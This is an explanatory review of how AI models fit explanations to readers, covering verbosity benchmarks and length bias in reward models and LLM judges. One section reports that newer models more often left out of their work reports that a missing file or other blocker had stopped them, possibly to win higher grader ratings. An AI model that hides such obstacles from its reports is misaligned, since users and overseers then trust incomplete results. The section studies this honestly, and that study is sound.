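This example uses the New York tower from Isaacs and Clark's experiment, with invented probabilities. An expert on the city understands "the Citicorp building" (3 words) with probability 0.95, and a novice with probability 0.2. Both understand "the building with the slanted roof" (6 words) with probability 0.8. If the speaker uses the name and then the description (9 words), the expert understands with probability 0.97 and the novice with probability 0.81. At $c = 0.05$, the utility of the name for the expert is ln 0.95 − 0.05 × 3, or about −0.20. The other values follow the same way, and the highest in each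 column is the best choice. The last column averages the two listeners' utilities, for a speaker who thinks each listener is equally likely.

| Phrase | Words | Expert | Novice | Speaker unsure which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 3 | **−0.20** | −1.76 | −0.98 |
| Description | 6 | −0.52 | **−0.52** | **−0.52** |
| Name and description | 9 | −0.48 | −0.66 | −0.57 |

The speaker should use the name with an expert and the description with a novice. How consistently the speaker does this depends on $\alpha$. A speaker addressing an expert uses the name about 91% of the time at $\alpha = 10$, but only about 40% of the time at $\alpha = 1$.

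When there is no penalty for extra words ($c = 0$), the longest phrase is best for both listeners, because it raises the expert's chance of understanding from 0.95 to 0.97 and the novice's from 0.8 to 0.81. These gains are tiny, but nothing offsets them, so the speaker says the same thing to both listeners despite knowing exactly who is listening.

The penalty for each word can be small. With these numbers, the speaker gives the expert the name and the novice the description at any penalty between about 0.004 and 0.46 per word. Above that range, the differences disappear again because the speaker gives everyone the bare name, which four out of five novices don't understand.

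To tailor an explanation, a speaker needs both a penalty on words and correct beliefs about the listener. A speaker who doesn't know who is listening gives everyone the description, which is twice as long as an expert needs. The speaker has to be about 80% sure of talking to an expert before using the bare name. A training reward that relied on a simulated listener would also need both the penalty and the correct beliefs.

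A speaker who mistakes a novice for an expert loses about 1.24 in utility, almost four times the 0.32 lost by mistaking an expert for a novice. On these numbers, the curse of knowledge is the worse error, and a speaker in doubt should lean toward explaining.

### What the model leaves out

The basic model can't explain Miss X's "series of sounds". If two phrases have the same literal meaning, the speaker in the model prefers the shorter one by the same ratio whatever she wants to convey, so a listener who hears the longer one learns nothing extra from it. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016) solve this by making the listener uncertain about what the phrases mean, so that a longer phrase can come to mean the less usual situation.

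The model needs further changes to explain Kravtchenko and Demberg's results. It must let the listener revise their beliefs about John's habits as well as about what he did that day. It must also give the exclamation mark some effect, for instance by including a chance that listeners miss or forget a plain remark. Changes like these let the model fit what people do, but it then predicts less in advance.

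The utility also ignores stakes. It depends only on whether the listener gets the meaning, so a misunderstanding about a building counts the same as one that deletes a day's work. The warning about `--hard` is worth including mostly because people who don't know about it can lose work. Grice had a broader reason for including some facts that nobody asked for. Because speakers often can't tell what a listener will do with information, they should include a detail if it is likely to answer many of the questions the listener might have next.

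The largest gap for assistants is that the penalty on an utterance isn't tied to either person's effort. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) allows the penalty to be based on length or on a language model's score, which favors ordinary phrasing. In conversation, a long sentence takes up both people's time. An assistant can write 500 words in seconds, but the user may need two minutes to read them. If the purpose is to fit the explanation to the listener, the penalty should mainly reflect the reader's effort.

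That changes the example, because readers can stop early. Suppose listeners stop after the name if it is enough for them, as it is for 95% of experts and 20% of novices. An expert then hears an average of 3.3 words of the nine-word phrase, and a novice hears 7.8. For the unsure speaker, the phrase's utility rises from −0.57 to −0.40, which is now higher than the description's. When the listener is known to be an expert, the phrase does about as well as the bare name. This only works if the name comes first, as it did for speakers in Heller, Gorman and Tanenhaus's study.

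Word count is also a crude measure of a reader's effort. If every word counts equally, "soft-reset to parent, index-preserving" scores as easy to read, although a beginner may have to read it three times and look up two of the terms. Assuming a lower chance of understanding would account for some of this difficulty, but not for the effort of a reader who eventually understands. Reading time would be a better measure. Wilson and Sperber accept that it can be measured but doubt that attention can, so even reading time would miss part of the effort of reading a dense answer.

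## Do reasoning-trained assistants misjudge how much to say?

Reasoning-trained assistants often misjudge how much to say, but so do assistants without reasoning training, and the tests so far don't show that reasoning training makes the problem worse. Most assistants write more than a simple question needs. When told who is reading, they adjust the length of an explanation more reliably than its difficulty, but they adjust much less when they have to find out for themselves.

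### Longer than a simple question needs

Borisov and colleagues measured excess length with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts released in January 2026. In 60 of them the user says almost nothing ("42", "fix this"), and the best reply is a short acknowledgment or a request to clarify. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one command or line of code. Each prompt comes with a minimal sufficient answer. If that answer has $B$ characters and the model's final answer has $L$, the score is

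$$\max(0,\ L - B)$$

One prompt asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius. The minimal answer is "0", so $B = 1$. An answer that also gives the Fahrenheit figure and adds that impurities and pressure can shift the freezing point is 147 characters long and scores 146. The answer "0°C" scores slightly above zero though it isn't verbose, so small differences in score mean little.

Borisov and colleagues give each model a single number, the average of its median scores on the three kinds of prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 had medians of 217.5 characters on the nearly empty prompts, 50.5 on the facts and 23 on the code, which average to 97. That average obscures a large difference: the model is close to minimal when the user wants a command, but writes a few sentences too many when the user has barely said anything.

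All 76 models wrote more than they needed to, with the excess ranging from 22.7 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were right because, they argued, almost any assistant can answer such easy questions.

Although GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from before reasoning training, the rest of the table doesn't support the conclusion that newer training made assistants long-winded. Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation and could well be chance. GPT-4o (167) and GPT-4 Turbo (252.5), which had no reasoning training, ran over by more than OpenAI's reasoning models o3 (84.3) and o4-mini (115.5). Olmo 3.1 32B Think, a reasoning model, did score 530.5, about twice as much as OLMo 2 32B Instruct from the same institute, but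 the two belong to different generations and differ in many ways besides reasoning.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Borisov and colleagues also ran 14 models both with reasoning switched on and with it off. The table gives both scores for seven of these models, each with its margin of error.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 ± 16.7 | 89.8 ± 22.0 |
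| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 ± 28.9 | 99.2 ± 29.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 111.8 ± 22.6 | 120.8 ± 22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285.0 ± 39.4 | 278.7 ± 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 476.2 ± 73.5 | 280.5 ± 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 426.2 ± 61.5 | 215.0 ± 82.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | 267.3 ± 35.5 | 800.3 ± 78.9 |

The margins overlap in 11 of the 14 pairs. In the other three, reasoning roughly halved the excess for DeepSeek-V3.2 and cut it by about 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but tripled it for Qwen-Plus.

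The large changes also come from different kinds of prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved mostly on code, where its median excess fell from 741 characters to 207.5, while its answers to factual questions hardly changed. Qwen-Plus got worse on every kind of prompt, especially factual questions, where the median rose from 119.5 characters to 1,125.5, or nearly 200 surplus words for a question such as naming a capital city. The count may include part of the reasoning trace, if the provider didn't return it separately. Such a large jump on the easiest questions suggests this possibility, but nothing confirms it.

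A longer reasoning trace doesn't always lead to a longer answer. Given the prompt "1", Olmo 3.1 Think produced a trace of more than 300 words about what the user might want, then answered "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a much shorter trace, which rejected asking for clarification because the assistant is supposed to be helpful, and then answered with a paragraph of facts about the number 1. That answer was too long because of a mistaken idea of what helping means, and more reasoning in the same direction wouldn't have shortened it.

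Borisov and colleagues think it plausible that reasoning makes the worst overruns longer, which medians wouldn't reveal.

Comparing a model's answers with reasoning on and off tests whether writing a trace first changes the answer that follows. It can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the model has gone through that training in both modes, and any habits it acquired there can appear in both. If the training had doubled the length of every answer, with reasoning on or off, the table would show no difference.

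A large difference between the two modes doesn't show that training is the cause either, because providers may use different settings or even different versions of the model for each. With some models, the switch may also have very little effect. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which Microsoft built to reason, scored 281.2 with reasoning off and 281.0 with it on.

These results also cover only models available by the end of 2025, so they predate GPT-6.2 and the other models of 2026.

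### When someone says who is reading

Ryskin and colleagues tested whether assistants change their answers for different users, which YapBench doesn't measure. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5, older models that are a useful comparison because they had no reasoning training. Each model described photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco to a user who either lived and worked in the city shown or came from an isolated region and had never been abroad.

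All three models wrote more for strangers than for locals. GPT-4o averaged 75 words for locals and 88 for strangers, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 126 and 165, and Gemini 1.5 averaged 51 and 64. They also used proportionally more names with locals, as New Yorkers did in the original experiment. So some audience design was present before reasoning training, but it was modest. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more for locals than either of the other models wrote for strangers, so a user's choice of model affected the length more than their knowledge of the city did.

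The length of the answers also depended on the user's purpose. When the user wanted to draw the scene from the description alone, GPT-4o's answers grew to about 160 words, and the difference in length between answers to locals and answers to strangers shrank to about two words, too little to distinguish from chance. This makes sense, because someone drawing a building needs to know what is in the picture whether or not they know the building's name.

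Explanations are harder to adjust to a reader than descriptions, because the reader has to follow the reasoning as well as recognize an object. For *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) collected 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall. They had models write three answers to each, for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. People then read GPT-4's answers to 400 of the questions and guessed the intended education level. They were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and they thought most answers were written for high school readers.

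For comparison, the researchers picked answers from the web for 40 of the questions, and raters matched 79% of these to the right level. That figure probably overstates somewhat how well people match answers to a reader's level. The graduate answers came from places like research journals and the elementary ones from a forum called Explain Like I'm Five, and a rater can tell those apart by style alone. Still, anyone with a search engine could have found these answers, so GPT-4 fell short of a fairly low standard.

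In a second study, readers judged whether an answer contained something new to them that they could connect to what they already knew. Readers with graduate training in physics found GPT-4's graduate-level answers informative in this sense for only 19% of the questions, the lowest share of any group.

Joshi and colleagues also scored four models' answers with the Flesch reading ease formula, which uses word and sentence length. Higher scores mean easier text.

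| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate | No reader given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

Three of the models wrote easier text for less educated readers, though individual answers varied so much that their difficulty overlapped across education levels. DeepSeek R1 Distill wrote text of about the same difficulty for readers with an elementary education and for high school graduates. It did adjust the length, and its answers for graduates took about 50% longer to read than those for elementary readers.

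Of the results in *ELI-WHY*, this one bears most directly on the hypothesis, because DeepSeek R1 Distill is the only one of the four models connected to reasoning training. The connection is indirect, since the model learned by imitating the output of DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model, and didn't go through reasoning training itself. Small size can't explain the result, because Llama 3.2 3B is smaller and adjusted far more. But DeepSeek R1 Distill is a single model, and its training may have differed from the others' in ways unrelated to reasoning.

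Panigrahi and August tested newer models with finer distinctions between readers. Each model rewrote an expert's answer to each of 98 scientific questions for five readers: a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. They then checked whether three measures rose at all four steps up in expertise: the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones, the number of separate facts, and the length.

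GPT-5.1 made each version longer than the last for 98% of the questions, but it increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 5%, about as often as four coin tosses all come up heads. It nearly always made the junior PhD student's version harder than the college student's, but it was less consistent after that. In 72% of cases, the senior researcher's version had no greater share of unfamiliar words than the postdoc's.

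That criterion is strict, and a senior researcher may not need more unfamiliar words than a postdoc. When the five readers ranged from a child to an expert, GPT-5.1 got the vocabulary right at every step for 18% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 60%. Like most people, the models adjust their vocabulary better between a child and an expert than between two scientists.

Panigrahi and August ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without its thinking mode. For the original five readers, thinking raised the share of questions on which the model got the vocabulary right from 33% to 46%, but lowered the share for the number of facts from 43% to 33% and for length from 100% to 87%. The model got all three right on 17 questions with thinking and 14 without. For the wider range of readers, it did so on 31 with thinking and 33 without. Thinking seems to help the model choose words for a reader, but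 not decide how much to tell them. This comparison has the same limitation as the one in YapBench, since both modes belong to an already trained model.

Models may also be less accurate when they write for experts. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten models explain 2,194 concepts, once for the general public and once for experts. Two other models graded the explanations from 1 to 5. The accuracy score of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 4.73 for the public to 3.72 for experts, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 4.72 to 3.41. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models make more factual errors when they write for experts.

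The drop may partly reflect the grading. The graders scored accuracy by comparing each explanation with definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary, but a good explanation for experts should depart from those. The graders also agreed less with human judges on the expert versions. Contrary to what the hypothesis would predict, o4-mini lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 and had the best overall record with experts among the ten models.

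Several of these tests rest on the assumption that experts want more explanation. Jiang and colleagues reward conciseness in explanations for the public, but depth, criticism and references in explanations for experts. Panigrahi and August count a version for a more senior reader as a failure if it is shorter. The models also wrote more for advanced readers. In *ELI-WHY*, GPT-4 averaged 4.6 sentences for elementary readers and 8.5 for graduates. Yet when the task was to describe a landmark, the models wrote less for people who knew the city. Both can be right, because an expert may want a full account of why something happens but only one line when they have forgotten a Git flag. A model that always writes more for experts will get the second case wrong, but these tests of explanation would still score its length as correct.

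### When the assistant has to find out

Users rarely state their level of education, so an assistant has to notice what they reveal in passing, if they reveal it at all. One of the YapBench prompts asks for the Git command that displays the status of the working directory and staging area. Only someone who has used Git would know those terms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, `git status`, and then explained that staged files are files ready to be committed, which might have suited a beginner. It also showed sample output and several variations on the command.

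A model with no information about the reader still has to choose how difficult to make its answer. When the prompt didn't specify a reader, GPT-4's answers in *ELI-WHY* were closest to its high school versions. On reading ease, the default answers from Llama and Qwen were closer to their graduate versions. An adult who left school early would find any of these answers hard to read.

A question's wording can also lead a model to answer at the wrong level. When raters thought a GPT-4 answer meant for high school or graduate readers was elementary, the question tended to resemble posts on Explain Like I'm Five. Joshi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had learned to answer such questions simply, whoever was asking. The prompts had stated the reader's education, so GPT-4 didn't need to infer it from the wording, which is otherwise a reasonable clue.

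Some users end up telling the assistant how complex its answers should be. In Panigrahi and August's user study, which used the reasoning model GPT-5 mini, 7 of the 16 participants eventually typed such a request. Four of those seven had not yet seen the version with a slider, so the slider can't have given them the idea.

People also learn about a listener as a conversation goes on, and say less once they share names for things. Ryskin and colleagues tested for this in GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo by having them describe the arrangement of the same five pictures three times, in a new order each time. From the first turn to the second, GPT-4o's descriptions got shorter by about 40 words and GPT-4 Turbo's by about 68.

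But the user's messages had also been getting shorter. When Ryskin and colleagues kept them about the same length, GPT-4 Turbo's drop halved to 34 words. In a version with 16 pictures and messages of constant length, GPT-4o's second description was instead about 34 words longer than its first. Ryskin and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly matching the user's messages rather than building on common ground.

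That conclusion may be right, but the simulated user also asked for more in the longer messages. In the first version, the user's last question was only whether the arrangement had changed. In the constant-length version, the user asked the model to explain how it had changed. A person would also give a longer answer to the second question, however much context they shared with the listener. The simulated user also never said "um" or asked which building the model meant. In the tangram experiments, replies like these let people shorten their descriptions safely.

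A user's past writing is another source of evidence. In *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025), models received examples of a user's past work and had to produce something consistent with them. With plenty of examples, general-purpose models beat reasoning models on more of the tasks. The reasoning models often failed to use the examples or follow the required format. This supports the hypothesis more than most of the evidence does, but the tasks concern personal style and preferences in general, and an assistant could fail at those and still explain Git at the right level.

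An assistant can also ask users what they prefer. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on this with ten sets of problems, from competition mathematics to social situations. They invented 100 users and gave each one preferences that depended on the problem, such as how much jargon or reassurance they wanted. Every model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, with the full list of preferences, and with an instruction to find out the preferences by asking, in at most five turns. A grader scored how well each answer met the preferences.

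The main measure is how much of the possible improvement a model achieved by asking:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score after asking} - \text{score knowing nothing}}{\text{score with full list} - \text{score knowing nothing}}$$

Suppose a model's answers score 3.0 out of 5 when it has no information about the user and 4.0 when it has the full list. If they score 3.2 after it asks questions, the measure is 20. A negative number means the user would have been better off with the generic answer.

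That happened in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, or 29%. The measure averages only about 7 across all 210, so asking questions provided very little of the benefit of knowing the preferences. Most models asked only one or two questions. Those that asked more tended to do better, but more questions would not necessarily have helped the others. When Li and colleagues fixed the number of questions, asking more improved the results on social problems and made them worse on mathematics and science.

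Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models less adaptable, but the reasoning-trained models didn't score consistently better or worse than the others. OpenAI's o4-mini gained from asking on all ten problem sets and averaged about 20, the best of the seven OpenAI models. Its predecessor, o3-mini, did worse than a generic answer on nine of the ten and averaged about −9, the lowest of the seven. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't produce a reasoning trace, averaged about 13 and −6. Google's results were also mixed. The reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 13, below Gemini 1.5 Flash at about 23 but above Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came between them, isn't a reasoning model and averaged about 7.

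Adapting to the user also lowered accuracy. Models solved 65.2% of the problems when they knew nothing about the user, 61.8% when they had the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. The drop was largest in competition mathematics. A developer who trains for a better fit would therefore need to check that accuracy holds up.

*PrefDisco* simulated users with language models that revealed only what they were asked for, and it used other models to write the preferences and grading criteria. People who checked which preferences were relevant to a problem agreed with each other only moderately. Real users may be easier to understand, since they tend to volunteer information. But they don't usually begin by telling the assistant to find out what they want, and without that instruction it might not ask.

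Impressions of the newest models suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows each major release closely, writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles with "what did the user want me to do". When the model came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Neither was talking specifically about length or reporting a measurement.

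### Leaving out what the user needs

Most of these tests are better at catching answers that say too much than answers that say too little. Saying too little can be the more serious fault, particularly when the assistant is reporting on its own work and the user hasn't watched it. OpenAI disclosed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out of their reports that something had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

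Suppose a user asks for the total sales from 12 monthly files, and the file for March is missing. If the assistant adds up the other 11 and reports the sum, the user will assume that nothing went wrong, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned a problem. Grice called this kind of unstated implication an implicature, and here it is false. The assistant could have prevented it by adding a sentence saying that the March file was missing. YapBench would count that sentence as excess if the minimal answer were just the total.

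The announcement also promotes both models as getting better results with fewer output tokens. A general drive to save tokens probably doesn't explain why a model would leave out a sentence about a missing file, since that sentence is very short compared with a reasoning trace. The models may instead have learned that reporting success earns a better grade. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, and a grader that can't tell the file is missing might well give a higher rating to a report that doesn't mention it. OpenAI seems to regard such omissions as a matter of honesty as well as style, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

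This comparison of two generations of reasoning models can't show whether reasoning training causes such omissions, only that they can become more common from one release to the next while a model improves in other ways. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models were evidently able to report the obstacle in many of the cases where they had left it out.

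## Do reward models learned from human preferences favour long answers?

Reward models from around 2023 clearly favoured long answers. Newer ones are less consistent, and some give correct answers lower scores for being wordy. The old preference was partly reasonable, because longer answers often contain more information. But the ratings used to train these models don't record whether the reader needed that information.

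### How choices become scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, alter it so that it outputs a single number instead of text, and train it on raters' choices between pairs of answers. The formula given earlier for predicting a choice from two scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In shorter notation, it is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

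Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the model incurs a loss of

$$-\ln \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.44 if the chosen answer scores 0.6 higher, and 1.04 if it scores 0.6 lower. The model therefore learns to give higher scores to any features the chosen answers tend to share, whether or not those features are good reasons for choosing them.

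Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to an answer's score, regardless of content. If two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the longer one scores 0.6 higher. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the model predicts that a rater will choose it 65% of the time. Fitting the model reverses this calculation. If raters choose the longer answer in 65 of 100 such pairs, the best-fitting score difference is ln(65/35), or about 0.6, which is 0.3 per 100 words. The shorter answer then needs 0.6 more from other qualities to score the same.

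A 65% preference may look mild, but training an assistant on the scores amplifies it. Developers usually limit this by penalising the assistant for drifting away from its starting version, $\pi_0$. The number β sets how strong that penalty is. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for the best possible assistant under this rule, which produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

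$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.6 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^6$, or about 400. An assistant that used to write the two answers equally often would almost never write the shorter one. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes the assistant towards the longer answer.

### What the early studies found

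*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain from preference training came from longer answers. Small Llama models were trained on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack), and artificial preferences between replies in a conversation (RLCD). Answers got longer in all three, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

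To separate the effect of length from other causes of improvement, the researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the improvement on WebGPT remained, and the rest came from answers getting longer. The share that remained was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% is rough because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. In a more restrained training run, whose answers averaged 120 tokens, the share was 15%.

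Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the learned reward model was used. The results on the other two datasets were just as close. This reflects poorly on the reward models, but it doesn't mean that the simulated raters cared only about length. Answers from the model trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Training for length evidently changed something else too, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

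The simulated raters were themselves language models, which may share the bias. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's choices with those of people who had rated the same pairs of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one, because it still tended to choose the longer. People in this dataset also favoured longer answers, but less strongly than GPT-4 did.

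AlpacaEval, a popular test, uses a model judge to compare an assistant's answers with a reference model's and reports how often the assistant wins. An assistant could raise its score by writing more, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Yann Dubois and colleagues, introduced a correction. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the assistant and the difference in length, and a corrected score that removes the part due to length. The correction raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98, which suggests that length influenced people's votes less than the judge's choices.

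### Some newer reward models lean the other way

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a 2023 reward model based on the language model DeBERTa and four newer ones that were at or near the top of a public ranking. They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, because a correct solution can be short or long. For each problem they took a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. They then had a language model add explanation and context to the correct answers, which raised their average length to 477 words. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

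| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

When the answers were about the same length, the older model did no better than chance. It did well on the verbose answers, presumably because they were long, since it couldn't identify the correct short answer. All four newer models were much better at recognising a concise correct answer, but did worse when the correct answer was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a short wrong answer above a long right one on 44% of the problems.

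A reward model can reasonably score a concise correct answer above a padded one, but the newer models penalised wordiness so heavily that an incorrect answer could outscore a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

A good reward model should mark down any mistakes that rewriting introduced into the correct answers, but such mistakes can't be the main cause of the drop in accuracy for two of the models. When Fein and colleagues removed the part of each model's internal activity that distinguished verbose answers from concise ones, accuracy on the verbose answers rose to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. It hardly changed for Skywork-Llama-8B, so something else may explain that model's smaller drop.

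The newer models don't always score longer answers lower. In another test, each model scored 64 answers to each of several hundred open-ended prompts. The average correlation between score and length was 0.17 for DeBERTa. Three of the newer models also slightly favoured longer answers, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13, while AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly favoured shorter ones, at −0.06. These answers varied naturally in length, whereas the GSM8K rewrites were nearly three times as long as the originals, so a reward model might well favour a little more detail but mark down a great deal more.

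Assistants are usually said to be long-winded because raters like long answers, reward models learn this preference, and assistants then learn to pad. This explanation fits the models of 2023 well, but we can no longer safely assume it applies to a new assistant without testing its reward model, which commercial developers rarely release. A reward model that penalises wordy answers could even lead an assistant to leave out steps that a beginner needs. Correcting for length can also create another problem. For example, a length penalty used by Lamparth and colleagues produced shorter but more overconfident answers.

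Researchers still treat the old bias towards long answers as unsolved. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduced a test for reward models, built from Arena votes in which people had rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

### Step scorers and model judges

Some reward models score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. Developers use them to find errors, to choose among several solutions, and sometimes to train other models. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened solution steps without changing their content, by duplicating text or having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in more words. The longer versions consistently scored higher than the originals.

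This affected which solutions the scorer picked. Given 16 solutions to each problem from a large Llama model, an ordinary step scorer picked ones that averaged 440 tokens and were correct 58% of the time. After Zheng and colleagues corrected it for length, its picks averaged 258 tokens and were correct 61.5% of the time. Much of the length the original scorer favoured therefore did not help reach the right answer. But such scorers judge the working, so they could lengthen a model's reasoning trace without necessarily lengthening the answer the user reads.

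General-purpose models that act as judges now differ a good deal in how they treat length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs of answers. Each pair contained an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter.

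| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score means it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, so its preference for brevity may be due to chance. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a much clearer preference for padding. All five judges could tell when extra length was useful. In another 25 pairs, where the shorter answer had been cut off partway, they chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

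Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly favoured answers with headings, bullets and bold type over plain prose with the same content. In a small check, two human raters chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. An assistant trained on such verdicts might turn a two-sentence answer into a bulleted list even if the judge had no length bias.

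The bias also appears in models that judge speech. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equally good, and every model tended to favour the longer one.

Judges like these can influence an assistant directly, as one did in the general chat part of Olmo 3 Think's training. The assistant's answers may get longer or shorter depending on which model the developer chose as judge.

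### Do longer answers simply contain more information?

Some of the preference for long answers may not be bias. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that LLM judges like longer answers mainly because they contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Information mass is how much information the answer contains, which tends to grow with length.

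Some of Hu and colleagues' evidence that judges don't simply prefer longer answers is strong. With GPT-4 as judge, answers pasted three times lost to the originals more often than they won, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for answers in different length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 21% for answers under 200 words to 71% for those of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67% for those of 800 to 1,000.

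Human raters also preferred GPT-4's answers to be detailed. They chose the answers it gave when the researchers asked for detail over its ordinary answers 62% of the time, and chose its concise answers over the ordinary ones only 11% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 66% and 16%. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested also scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. A reward model that learned from people like these raters would be right to predict that they would choose the detailed answer.

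Shortness may not be the only reason the concise answers did so badly. Even against reference answers in the same length range, they won only 30% of the time with human raters. The instruction asked for only the most crucial points, so the answers may have left out something the raters wanted. Alternatively, they could still have been much shorter than the references, since the lowest range covers anything up to 200 words.

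The argument also implies that extra words without extra information shouldn't help. That was true of GPT-4 with the tripled answers, but Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padded answers in Soumik's test, and the step scorers in *CoLD* gave higher scores even to duplicated text. Even GPT-4 chose a much longer answer than people did in an example from Hu and colleagues. The task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 chose an answer of about 600 words, while people chose one of about 200. More information therefore explains part of the preference for length, and how much depends on the judge.

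Extra information is also more useful for some questions than others. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on the WebGPT ratings. Its scores had a 0.51 correlation with answer length, and it predicted 62% of the human choices correctly. Two existing methods for removing the influence of length lowered this accuracy to 59% and 58%, so length had helped the model predict what people wanted. Letting the influence of length vary with the question raised accuracy slightly, to 63%. In Reddit discussions, the link between an answer's length and its human rating also varied between communities, such as those for academia, baking and legal advice.

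### What a rating leaves out

Even if reward models rewarded length only for the information it adds, they could still fail to measure whether an explanation suits its reader. Hu and colleagues measure information mass with entropy, which depends on the text and the prompt. A sentence explaining what a commit is therefore adds the same information mass for a reader who has never used Git as for one who has used it for ten years and learns nothing new from it.

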